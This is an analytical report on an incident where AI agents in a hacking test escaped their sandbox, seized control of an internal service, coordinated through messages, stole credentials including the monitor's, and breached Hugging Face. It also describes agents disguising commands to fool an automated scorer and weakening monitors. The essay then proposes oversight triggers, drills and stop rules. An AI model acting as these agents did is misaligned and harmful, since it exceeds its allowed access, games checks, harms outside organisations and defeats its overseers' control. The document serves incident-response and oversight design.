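The responders of 27 June understood more. They found that agents were using the service to pass messages and to move through the network. They apparently did not find that agents had taken administrator control of it the previous evening, since OpenAI first mentions evidence of this in its account of 5 July. So their advice was based on incomplete information, though what they did know was serious. The agents' activity continued for another week, until its volume brought the service down late on 4 July.

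By the usual standards of computer security, the response on 5 and 6 July was good. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt service running less than five and a half hours later. They blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet again, and by that afternoon the agents were exchanging messages. The first confirmed theft of information from Hugging Face's systems came early on 11 July.

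No monitor alerted OpenAI to that intrusion. The alert on 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. Responders connected the two on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI had been in touch with Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer.

Even then, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to end the ExploitGym runs. In that period agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI believed it had shut down the remaining work that used this family of models by 23 July, but staff then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The company has since been building tools that can find and halt tests by type, which suggests that responders in July had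 no single emergency stop.

### The condition that called for action

The agents' use of the internet was the clearer of the two signs. OpenAI had decided which agents could have access, so a responder could see that something had failed without working out an agent's purpose. The situation was much like that of the tank whose level is above 91% with liquid still flowing in, because the automatic protection should have acted but had not.

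The messages were harder to judge. A log can show that one agent asked another for a file, but a person has to infer whether the request is a curiosity or the start of coordinated misconduct. Early on, the agents could leave messages without exploiting a flaw. They used credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading software, so they would have looked like authorised users to a security tool.

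During a hacking test, almost anything that looks like hacking also has a possible innocent explanation. Scanning a network is normal behaviour for an agent whose task is to break into a computer, and the responders of 27 June knew that a test was running. They may have reasoned that the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked. If so, they missed that the agents were scanning OpenAI's network and not their assigned targets. Operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake about a hot pipe, because they already had a harmless explanation for the high reading. OpenAI does not say whether its responders reasoned this way.

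The agents later sent more messages than anyone could have read as they arrived. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' conduct at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. That is nearly ten a minute, almost twice the average rate of alarms on the day of the Toledo fire. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of their analysis. But even a few messages were enough to show a responder that something was wrong, because isolated agents should not have been sending any.

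Concealment is also a poor explanation. METR found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. METR looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onwards, so its findings do not cover May and June, but staff noticed the behaviour in those months.

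### Neither a safety incident nor a security incident

OpenAI acknowledges that agent behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A security team looks for intruders, stolen credentials and software flaws. A model safety team studies what models do when given a task and whether training has led to unwanted behaviour. Agents that use the company's own credentials to leave each other notes can fall outside both teams' usual work.

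The responses in June and July fit this explanation. The on-call staff let the test run while agents were passing messages and moving through the network. Responders did take a server offline the same day when it had failed and somebody had created unauthorised accounts on it. The second event was more serious, but it was also a kind that security staff already knew how to handle.

The responders found the flaw and closed it. That is usually enough for a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve, but a model may look for another way around the fix. Rebuilding the service removed the agents' messages but did not undo what the main model behind the later intrusion had learned. That model was trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI's review after the incident found that some of those training runs had rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings.

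The test also kept giving agents a reason to look for a way out. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI closed one way out and, on 7 July, put agents back to work on the same test.

At 12:56 on 6 July, nearly twelve hours after the rebuild, the service logged three failed attempts to reach outside addresses. A security engineer could reasonably take these failures as proof that the repair worked, but someone concerned with the agents' behaviour might have noticed that the agents were still trying, a small sign that the repair might not be enough. OpenAI does not say whether anybody looked at the log entries at the time.

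In the tank example, the tank stays shut down after a missed trip until someone has found the fault. OpenAI's responders had found a fault, but nobody had established why so many agents were misusing the service. The leaders of the response could hardly have asked why, because they did not know about the messages.

### Whether the signs were clear at the time

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", conceding, as it did not in the report, that staff ought to have acted differently.

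Outside observers have been harsher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before he resigned, criticised its wider approach in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI fixes problems only once they appear, and that AI companies should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. The repair and restart in early July fit his description. The nuclear industry is an awkward model, though, because its regulator shared the lesson of Davis-Besse only after Three Mile Island.

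Warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, and this defence of the responders deserves some weight because OpenAI has not published how many alerts its on-call staff handled in those weeks. Letting the test continue would be an understandable habit if they had investigated 200 cases of agents scanning the wrong network and 199 had proved harmless, but much harder to defend if the alert of 27 June was the only one.

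Other companies' experience also suggests that this was not unusual carelessness by a few people. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, New York Times). Even one of the outside investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence and devoted a section to what was surprising about it.

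But the responders' lack of hindsight excuses some decisions better than others. The excuse is strongest for 27 June, when they had an ambiguous alert from a hacking test and apparently did not know that agents controlled the service. It is weaker for late May, because unauthorised internet access broke OpenAI's own restriction. It is weakest for the restart on 7 July. By then the company as a whole had seen messages between agents, repeated internet access and the takeover of an internal server. That was enough to conclude that the agents were not staying within the limits OpenAI had set, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

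Frenkel and colleagues saw emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. At least two people had therefore identified part of the problem in advance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued the company. In a statement quoted in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, his office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. OpenAI can contest this allegation in court.

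OpenAI has tried to show that better monitoring would have changed the outcome. It replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff on call on 27 June had received an alert two weeks before the breach.

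An earlier halt also might not have prevented the intrusion. The tests stopped in early July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Stopping on 27 June would have helped only if someone had then found out why the agents were behaving this way and refused to restart the tests until OpenAI had dealt with the cause.

### Knowledge, escalation and authority

People who see a warning and do not act may lack the knowledge to understand it, a rule on whom to inform, or the authority to stop what they are watching. Each gap needs a different remedy. A course on how agents can coordinate would not help a responder who understands the danger but does not know whom to call.

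**Missing knowledge** explains part of what happened. OpenAI writes that in early July the wider implications of the messages and the internet access "were not yet understood". Its enquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July also suggests that the people who made it did not suspect that OpenAI's agents might be responsible. But at least two groups of staff had seen what the agents were doing, so if they lacked any knowledge, it was of where this could lead.

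**Missing escalation rules** explain why the facts did not reach OpenAI's leaders. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know that the agents had a message board, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in use in May. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs of misalignment" contributed to the incident. It uses "misalignment" to mean models acting against their developers' intentions.

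In its technical report, OpenAI committed to defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each is and which teams must respond. It still had to write these rules in August, which is further evidence that it probably lacked adequate ones in June. However, OpenAI already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents and has not published the version in force at the time, so a suitable rule may have existed that staff did not apply.

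**Missing authority** is the hardest of the three to establish. OpenAI writes that on 27 June the on-call staff "advised" that nobody needed to stop the run, which may mean that the decision belonged to someone else. But we have no evidence that they wanted to stop the test and could not. On 5 and 19 July responders took systems offline and ended test runs, so somebody on duty could do this, at least in an obvious emergency. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has not said who approved the restart on 7 July, a decision that mattered at least as much as the advice of 27 June.

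The emails that Frenkel and colleagues describe concern a different kind of authority, the authority to add protections to the tests. Executives told the two employees that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no further protections. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. If the employees' account is right, they saw the weakness but could not correct it, and the executives who had that authority put the schedule first. That would help to explain why the reasoning monitors did not cover these tests. It does not show that the responders of 27 June felt the same pressure or knew about the emails.

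The evidence is strongest for a combination of missing escalation rules and a poor understanding of what the agents' behaviour meant. Babcock & Wilcox similarly failed to act on Joseph Kelly's memorandum before Three Mile Island. Kelly, however, had understood the danger and proposed an instruction, while OpenAI's responders described the behaviour correctly but judged that it could continue.

### What the responders had been taught

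OpenAI has not described its responders' training, so nobody outside the company can say for certain that this was a training gap. Nothing it has published shows whether they had learned how agents might leave a sandbox, practised stopping a test, or been told that unauthorised messages between agents were a reason to stop one. OpenAI did rely on its on-call staff to judge the situation on 27 June. A gap is likely if the company had no written rule for this behaviour, because its instructors would have had nothing definite to teach.

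A few interviews could settle much of this. Interviewers could ask the responders of 27 June what they expected to happen if the messages continued, whom they would have told if they had been worried, and whether they could have ended the run themselves. Their answers would help show whether they lacked knowledge or lacked rules or authority. The team that saw the first signs in May could answer the same questions and say whether it told anyone.

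The outside investigation did not do this, because the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own investigation process. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. In early October it dismissed two researchers who had worked on its own investigation. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the two researchers and a third dismissed colleague warned that such firings make staff afraid to speak up.

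## Setting and teaching intervention triggers for AI agents

A company that expects its on-call staff to stop a misbehaving AI agent has to tell them which behaviour to look for and what to do when they are unsure. OpenAI announced rules for this after the July incident. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices. European Union law sets duties for human overseers. Employers still have much to work out themselves, because it is harder to define a trigger for an agent's conduct than for the level in a tank.

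### From a reading to a judgement

The tank operator in the first section could recognise a missed trip from two readings, and the rim of the tank determined how much time was left to act. Behaviour that staff have to infer, such as deception or going beyond the task, has no such physical limit. One unexpected message between agents may be a file left over from an earlier run, and a thousand probably mean coordination, but there is no agreed number in between at which staff should act.

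Log entries also don't always show whether an action was authorised. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an account can have permission to use a tool in ways the task does not authorise. A company may let a purchasing agent compare offers but not place an order, or let a research agent read a project's code but not contact its maintainers. A forbidden order looks the same in the log as a permitted one, so only someone who knows the assignment can tell them apart.

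The written assignment is therefore the nearest equivalent to a trip point. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks developers to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. If responders have the same instructions, a finding such as "the agent contacted a maintainer, which its scope forbids" is almost as definite as a level reading. Without them, responders have to guess what the researchers wanted.

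An agent writes the reasoning text and final summary that responders read, and it may also be able to change the files that record its activity. A level sensor's faults, by contrast, don't depend on what the liquid is doing. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder notes that agents have already weakened the monitors watching them, and he advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. A log kept by the system the agent contacted is better evidence, just as a second level sensor is more useful if it has its own wiring.

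A responder who reruns a suspicious session and sees nothing odd has not shown that the alert was false. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. It counts false alarms, hits (real dangers that the observer reports) and misses (real dangers that the observer overlooks).

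Suppose that one agent session in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 99% of the bad sessions but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million sessions would produce these results:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad sessions | 99 hits | 1 miss |
| 999,900 harmless sessions | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correctly left alone |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, responders will spend about 2,500 hours on them, or about 25 hours for every bad session they find. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time but would let all 99 bad sessions continue.

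In general, if b is the share of sessions that are bad, h the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f).

When bad sessions are rare, the rate of wrong flags (f) matters far more than the share of bad sessions caught (h). Catching every bad session would add one hit per million sessions, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms and raise the share of alerts that are real to 9%.

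An employer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alert goes out, but the monitor will then miss more bad sessions. If it scores each session for suspicion, and the scores of bad and harmless sessions follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags only 1 harmless session in 10,000 would catch about 82% of the bad ones. In a million sessions, 100 of them bad, the monitor would produce 82 hits and 100 false alarms. Operators would have far fewer alerts to review, but 18 bad sessions would go unnoticed instead of one.

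The starting figure of one in 10,000 would be far too low for some tests. Eurasia Review reports that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Investigators found no resulting harm. The Institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary products. In those 122 runs, the invented monitor would have flagged about ten with unauthorised actions and one without, so about 90% of its alerts would have been correct.

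Hacking tests probably also cause more false alarms, since the task often involves scanning a network. Even if the monitor flagged a fifth of the harmless runs, nearly a third of its alerts would still be real. Responders should therefore take an alert more seriously when they learn it comes from a hacking test with reduced safeguards, although the test also makes an innocent explanation easy to find.

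Bad sessions also cluster. Of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July incident, about 700 took part in the attack, according to the METR investigation cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Once staff have confirmed one bad session, the next alert from the same test is much more likely to be real than the average alert.

### Choosing practice cases

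If a course copied the real proportion of bad sessions, a trainee who worked through twenty alerts would have about an 82% chance of seeing none. If half the cases are bad sessions, trainees get enough examples to learn from, but they also learn to expect bad sessions far more often than they will see them at work.

Suppose a trainee correctly stops 18 of 20 bad sessions and wrongly stops 4 of 20 harmless ones, a respectable score of 34 out of 40. At the same rates, the trainee would stop 89 bad sessions and about 2,000 harmless ones across the 10,098 alerts in the example. Instructors should record the rates of correct and wrong stops separately and tell trainees how rare bad sessions are, so that they can see what results their classroom habits would produce on a shift.

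After the course, an employer can plant known bad cases among ordinary alerts. Airports do something similar with X-ray screeners, using software that adds pictures of weapons to images of passengers' bags. Adding 500 planted cases to the 10,098 alerts would make about one alert in 18 worth stopping for, and the employer could measure how many of the planted cases the responders caught. The responders should know that some cases are planted, but they must treat each alert as real until told otherwise.

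The cases also need to be of different kinds. In the experiments on automation failures, students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Responders therefore need to practise with bad sessions that have a plausible innocent explanation, harmless sessions that look alarming, and agent summaries that contradict the logs.

Operators also need training cases without an alert, since the monitor will miss some bad sessions and staff will learn of these from elsewhere, if at all. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company says this went undetected for 72 days. An instructor could open an exercise with an email from a puzzled stranger and see whether the recipient knows where to send it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up a channel for such reports.

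### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI is developing severity levels for behaviour that may indicate misalignment, each with its own response. Its examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs, and getting around another organisation's security controls. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those who respond can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

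On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to let it continue. As with a written shutdown limit at a refinery, nobody has to convince others of their suspicion before acting.

Training should teach responders to call an alert false only if the behaviour did not happen or the written assignment allowed it. The alert of 27 June was accurate, because agents were scanning OpenAI's network. If responders treated a true alert as false because the behaviour had a tolerable explanation, they could follow the new rule and still let the same test continue.

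OpenAI aims to notify staff within half an hour of its monitors finding something concerning, which may extend the delay before a pause from 30 minutes to as much as an hour. At the July rate of nearly ten messages and files a minute, agents could exchange almost 600 in that hour. This would still be faster than the response on 19 July, which took more than five hours.

OpenAI says its newer monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the July breach. If that is right, an hour's delay would not have mattered, provided the responders had paused the right agents and kept them paused.

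OpenAI has also promised to clarify who can decide to isolate a system, impose other containment measures or notify outsiders. Its August report lists these decisions but does not assign each to a particular job. A responder on a night shift needs the job title and telephone number of the person responsible for each decision. OpenAI's plan of action also leaves out training and drills for responders, although the 30-minute rule relies heavily on their judgement.

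### Control incidents and near misses

The agencies' practices apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call such agents "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices therefore cover agents that already exist.

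NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant, uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the policies, controls or security measures set by their operator (the organisation running them). These measures can be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the task or keep it under human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

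These definitions would have helped with the events at OpenAI that did not clearly belong to either its safety team or its security team. The unauthorised internet access in late May would count as a control incident if OpenAI judged it significant. The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July look like a near miss. If staff had been required to review near misses before restarting a test, someone would have had to examine those log entries before 7 July.

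"Significant" leaves room for disagreement. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, so two companies could grade the same event differently. The agencies list severity scores among the areas that need more work.

The term "uninstructed" is hard to apply during an emergency. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. In TechRadar, the security company's co-founder calls this exclusion a blind spot. Establishing the cause may take days, and the agent could do the same damage whatever the cause, so the responder should stop the agent first and leave the classification to the investigators.

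The practices also call for a control policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. According to The Vanguard USA, organisations should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Including monitors is valuable because an operator may see the same empty alert list when a monitor has failed as when the agents are doing nothing wrong.

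Before a restart, the practices would have staff check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. A lawyers' summary in National Law Review suggests replaying the recorded activity as one way to check. Someone must also document the decision and the remaining risk, which senior leaders must find acceptable. OpenAI's leaders could hardly have met this standard on 7 July, because they could not have checked the new controls against a message board they did not know about.

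The document's main training provision is to "run drills and simulations" covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. It gives no frequency, pass mark or list of scenarios, much like IEC 61511's guidance on operator training. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) nevertheless calls the document the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance for test sandboxes. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, even though it is voluntary.

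### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, says more about what the people watching an AI system must understand. Articles 14 and 26 cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a power grid. Article 14 requires the system's provider to make it possible for overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

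- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

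The Act improves on the training list in IEC 61511 by mentioning automation bias, but "remain aware" is a weak goal. In the missed-alarm experiment, most of the students who had only been warned still overlooked the aid's first failure, so a deployer that wants effective oversight will have to provide practice as well as warnings.

Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, as OpenAI was, would therefore generally fall outside both articles.

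| | OpenAI | NIST, NSA and CISA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Company policy, partly still in development | Voluntary | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| What should prompt action | Crossing boundaries, unauthorised coordination | Control incidents, near misses, failed controls or monitors | Anomalies; risks to health, safety or rights |
| Default response | Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Shut down the affected activity automatically and pause similar agents | Suspend use if there is reason to see a risk |
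| Who decides | Paged staff can end experiments | Senior leaders approve starts and restarts | Overseers with the necessary authority |
| Preparation of staff | No drills in the published plan | Drills and simulations | Competence and training |

### A sample training sheet

An employer still has to turn such rules into something a new responder can learn. The sheet below is an invented example for a company that tests agents in sandboxes. "Scope" means the written assignment, including the systems and tools the agent may use.

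| Behaviour | Evidence | Innocent explanation to check | Default action | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the internet without permission | Network log shows a successful connection that the scope forbids | Someone approved access but did not update the scope | Stop the session and pause the rest of the test | At once; check afterwards | On-call responder |
| Isolated agents exchange messages | One agent reads something another wrote | The test allows teamwork | Pause every agent that can use the same channel | 30 minutes | On-call responder |
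| Agent probes a system outside its targets | Address is missing from the target list | Staff moved the target | Pause the session | 10 minutes | On-call responder |
| Agent's report contradicts the logs | It reports a check that no system recorded | Ordinary error, or a delayed log | Withhold the result and preserve the records | 2 hours | Model behaviour specialist |
| Monitor goes silent | No data from sessions that are still running | Planned maintenance | Pause the sessions it covers | 10 minutes | On-call responder |
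| Attempts to leave the sandbox fail | Network log shows refused connections | Software looking for updates | Record a near miss; pause if attempts continue after a repair | Before the next restart | Head of incident response |

Most of the rows describe something a responder can find in a log. "Deception" is not listed because the responder on duty would have to prove intent. A report that contradicts the logs is enough reason to withhold the result, and specialists can work out later whether the discrepancy was a mistake or deliberate.

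The responder should check the explanation in the innocent explanations column. For the third row, "It's a hacking test" is not enough, because the responder has to compare the address with the target list. If the responder cannot confirm the explanation within the limit, the default action applies.

An employer can set the time limits as the tank's designers would, by estimating how long an agent needs to cause harm and subtracting the time needed to stop it. On 26 June, agents at OpenAI created a new administrator account 13 minutes after they first obtained administrator access. A 30-minute check would have been too slow to prevent that, so the first row requires an immediate stop. Messages usually leave more time, but their limit should be shorter if agents are sharing passwords or working methods.

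The last column has to match what people can actually do. If the responder needs a researcher's account to end a session, the sheet is wrong to list the responder as the decider, because the researcher actually decides.

### Drills that end with a stop

Many available exercises test discussion. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. In 2024, CISA held an exercise with more than 50 experts that, according to SecurityWeek, dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system or the systems and data connected to it. OpenAI's responders instead faced danger from the agents themselves.

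A discussion is an easy way to discover that two managers each expect the other to approve a shutdown. Saul (2026), who leads a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree showing the consequences of doing nothing and what they can isolate without disrupting normal services. Responders can test the tree in a meeting by following it for each row of the training sheet.

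Only a practical drill can show that an order to stop an agent works. Homeland Security Newswire describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to its systems and is no longer doing anything. The drill should also cover agents working as a team. In July, OpenAI found a version of its model still running six days after it believed it had shut down every version, which is the kind of failure the drill checks for.

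A full exercise could begin with an unannounced page to the on-call responder, based on the stored record of an earlier incident, while harmless agents run in a separate test environment. The instructor would write the pass criteria beforehand: the responder checks the scope, pauses the right sessions within the time limit, confirms from an independent log that activity has stopped, and informs the person named on the sheet. Later, a colleague would ask to restart the test because a deadline is close. To pass this part, the responder would send the request to whoever has authority over restarts, along with a description of what is still unexplained.

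### When the agents are faster than the responders

Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The 13 minutes at OpenAI support this warning. A responder who takes five minutes to answer a page and ten to read the logs would be too late, and better training would save only a few minutes.

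Automatic equipment should handle the fastest and clearest cases, as it does in chemical plants. For example, software can detect when an agent reaches the internet without permission and end the session. The US practices call for automatic shutdown, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests when nobody answers a page. Operators would then have to know what the automatic stop should do, how to tell that it has failed, and how to stop the agents another way. They could revoke an agent's credentials or cut its network connection, much as a plant operator closes a valve by hand.

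That leaves people with the slower, more ambiguous cases, such as a report that does not match the logs. They may have time to think about these, but they will have fewer clear examples to learn from, because the software will have handled the obvious ones before anyone looked.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

A list of triggers can cover only what its writers thought of. After OpenAI rebuilt its software service in July, agents found a different way to leave each other messages there. A trigger that described the old method would have missed the new one, while a trigger such as "isolated agents exchange messages", which names no method, would have covered both.

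Broad wording helps only within a category that someone has foreseen, so the sheet also needs a row for any action outside the scope that nobody can explain within 30 minutes, with a pause as the default. That row will cause more false alarms than the others and depend more on the responder's judgement. It is still worth having, because without it a responder who finds something strange and sees no matching row may conclude that it is allowed.

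Near misses can supply new rows. Eurasia Review proposes that each record state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it and what effects followed. If companies share these records, they could train their responders on each other's experience. The experiment with Dutch pilots is a reason for caution, since varied practice did not measurably help them with an unrelated surprise.

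### The cost of stopping

A default pause also makes researchers lose computing time and may force them to repeat a long test, and pausing a working service can affect customers. In the earlier example, stopping every flagged session would catch 99 bad sessions but cause 9,999 needless pauses. If each pause prevents all the harm from a bad session, the policy is worthwhile only when one bad session does more than 9,999 ÷ 99 = 101 times as much harm as a needless pause.

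A short check before each pause changes this considerably. Suppose responders can clear 95% of the false alarms within 30 minutes and never clear a bad session by mistake. They would then make about 500 needless pauses, and the policy would be worthwhile if a bad session did just over five times as much harm as a needless pause. But the company has to pay for the checks, and bad sessions run for another half an hour.

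Nobody has reliable figures for the harm, and the assumption that responders never clear a bad session is optimistic. Still, the calculation supports checking first when an alert is ambiguous and harm takes hours to develop, and stopping the agent immediately when it has crossed a boundary that could let it do serious damage within minutes. It also supports a default pause for the most severe alerts, if the company keeps them rare. If pages come every night and nearly all prove harmless, responders will have the same reason to disable the pause that plant operators have to bypass a trip that keeps stopping production.
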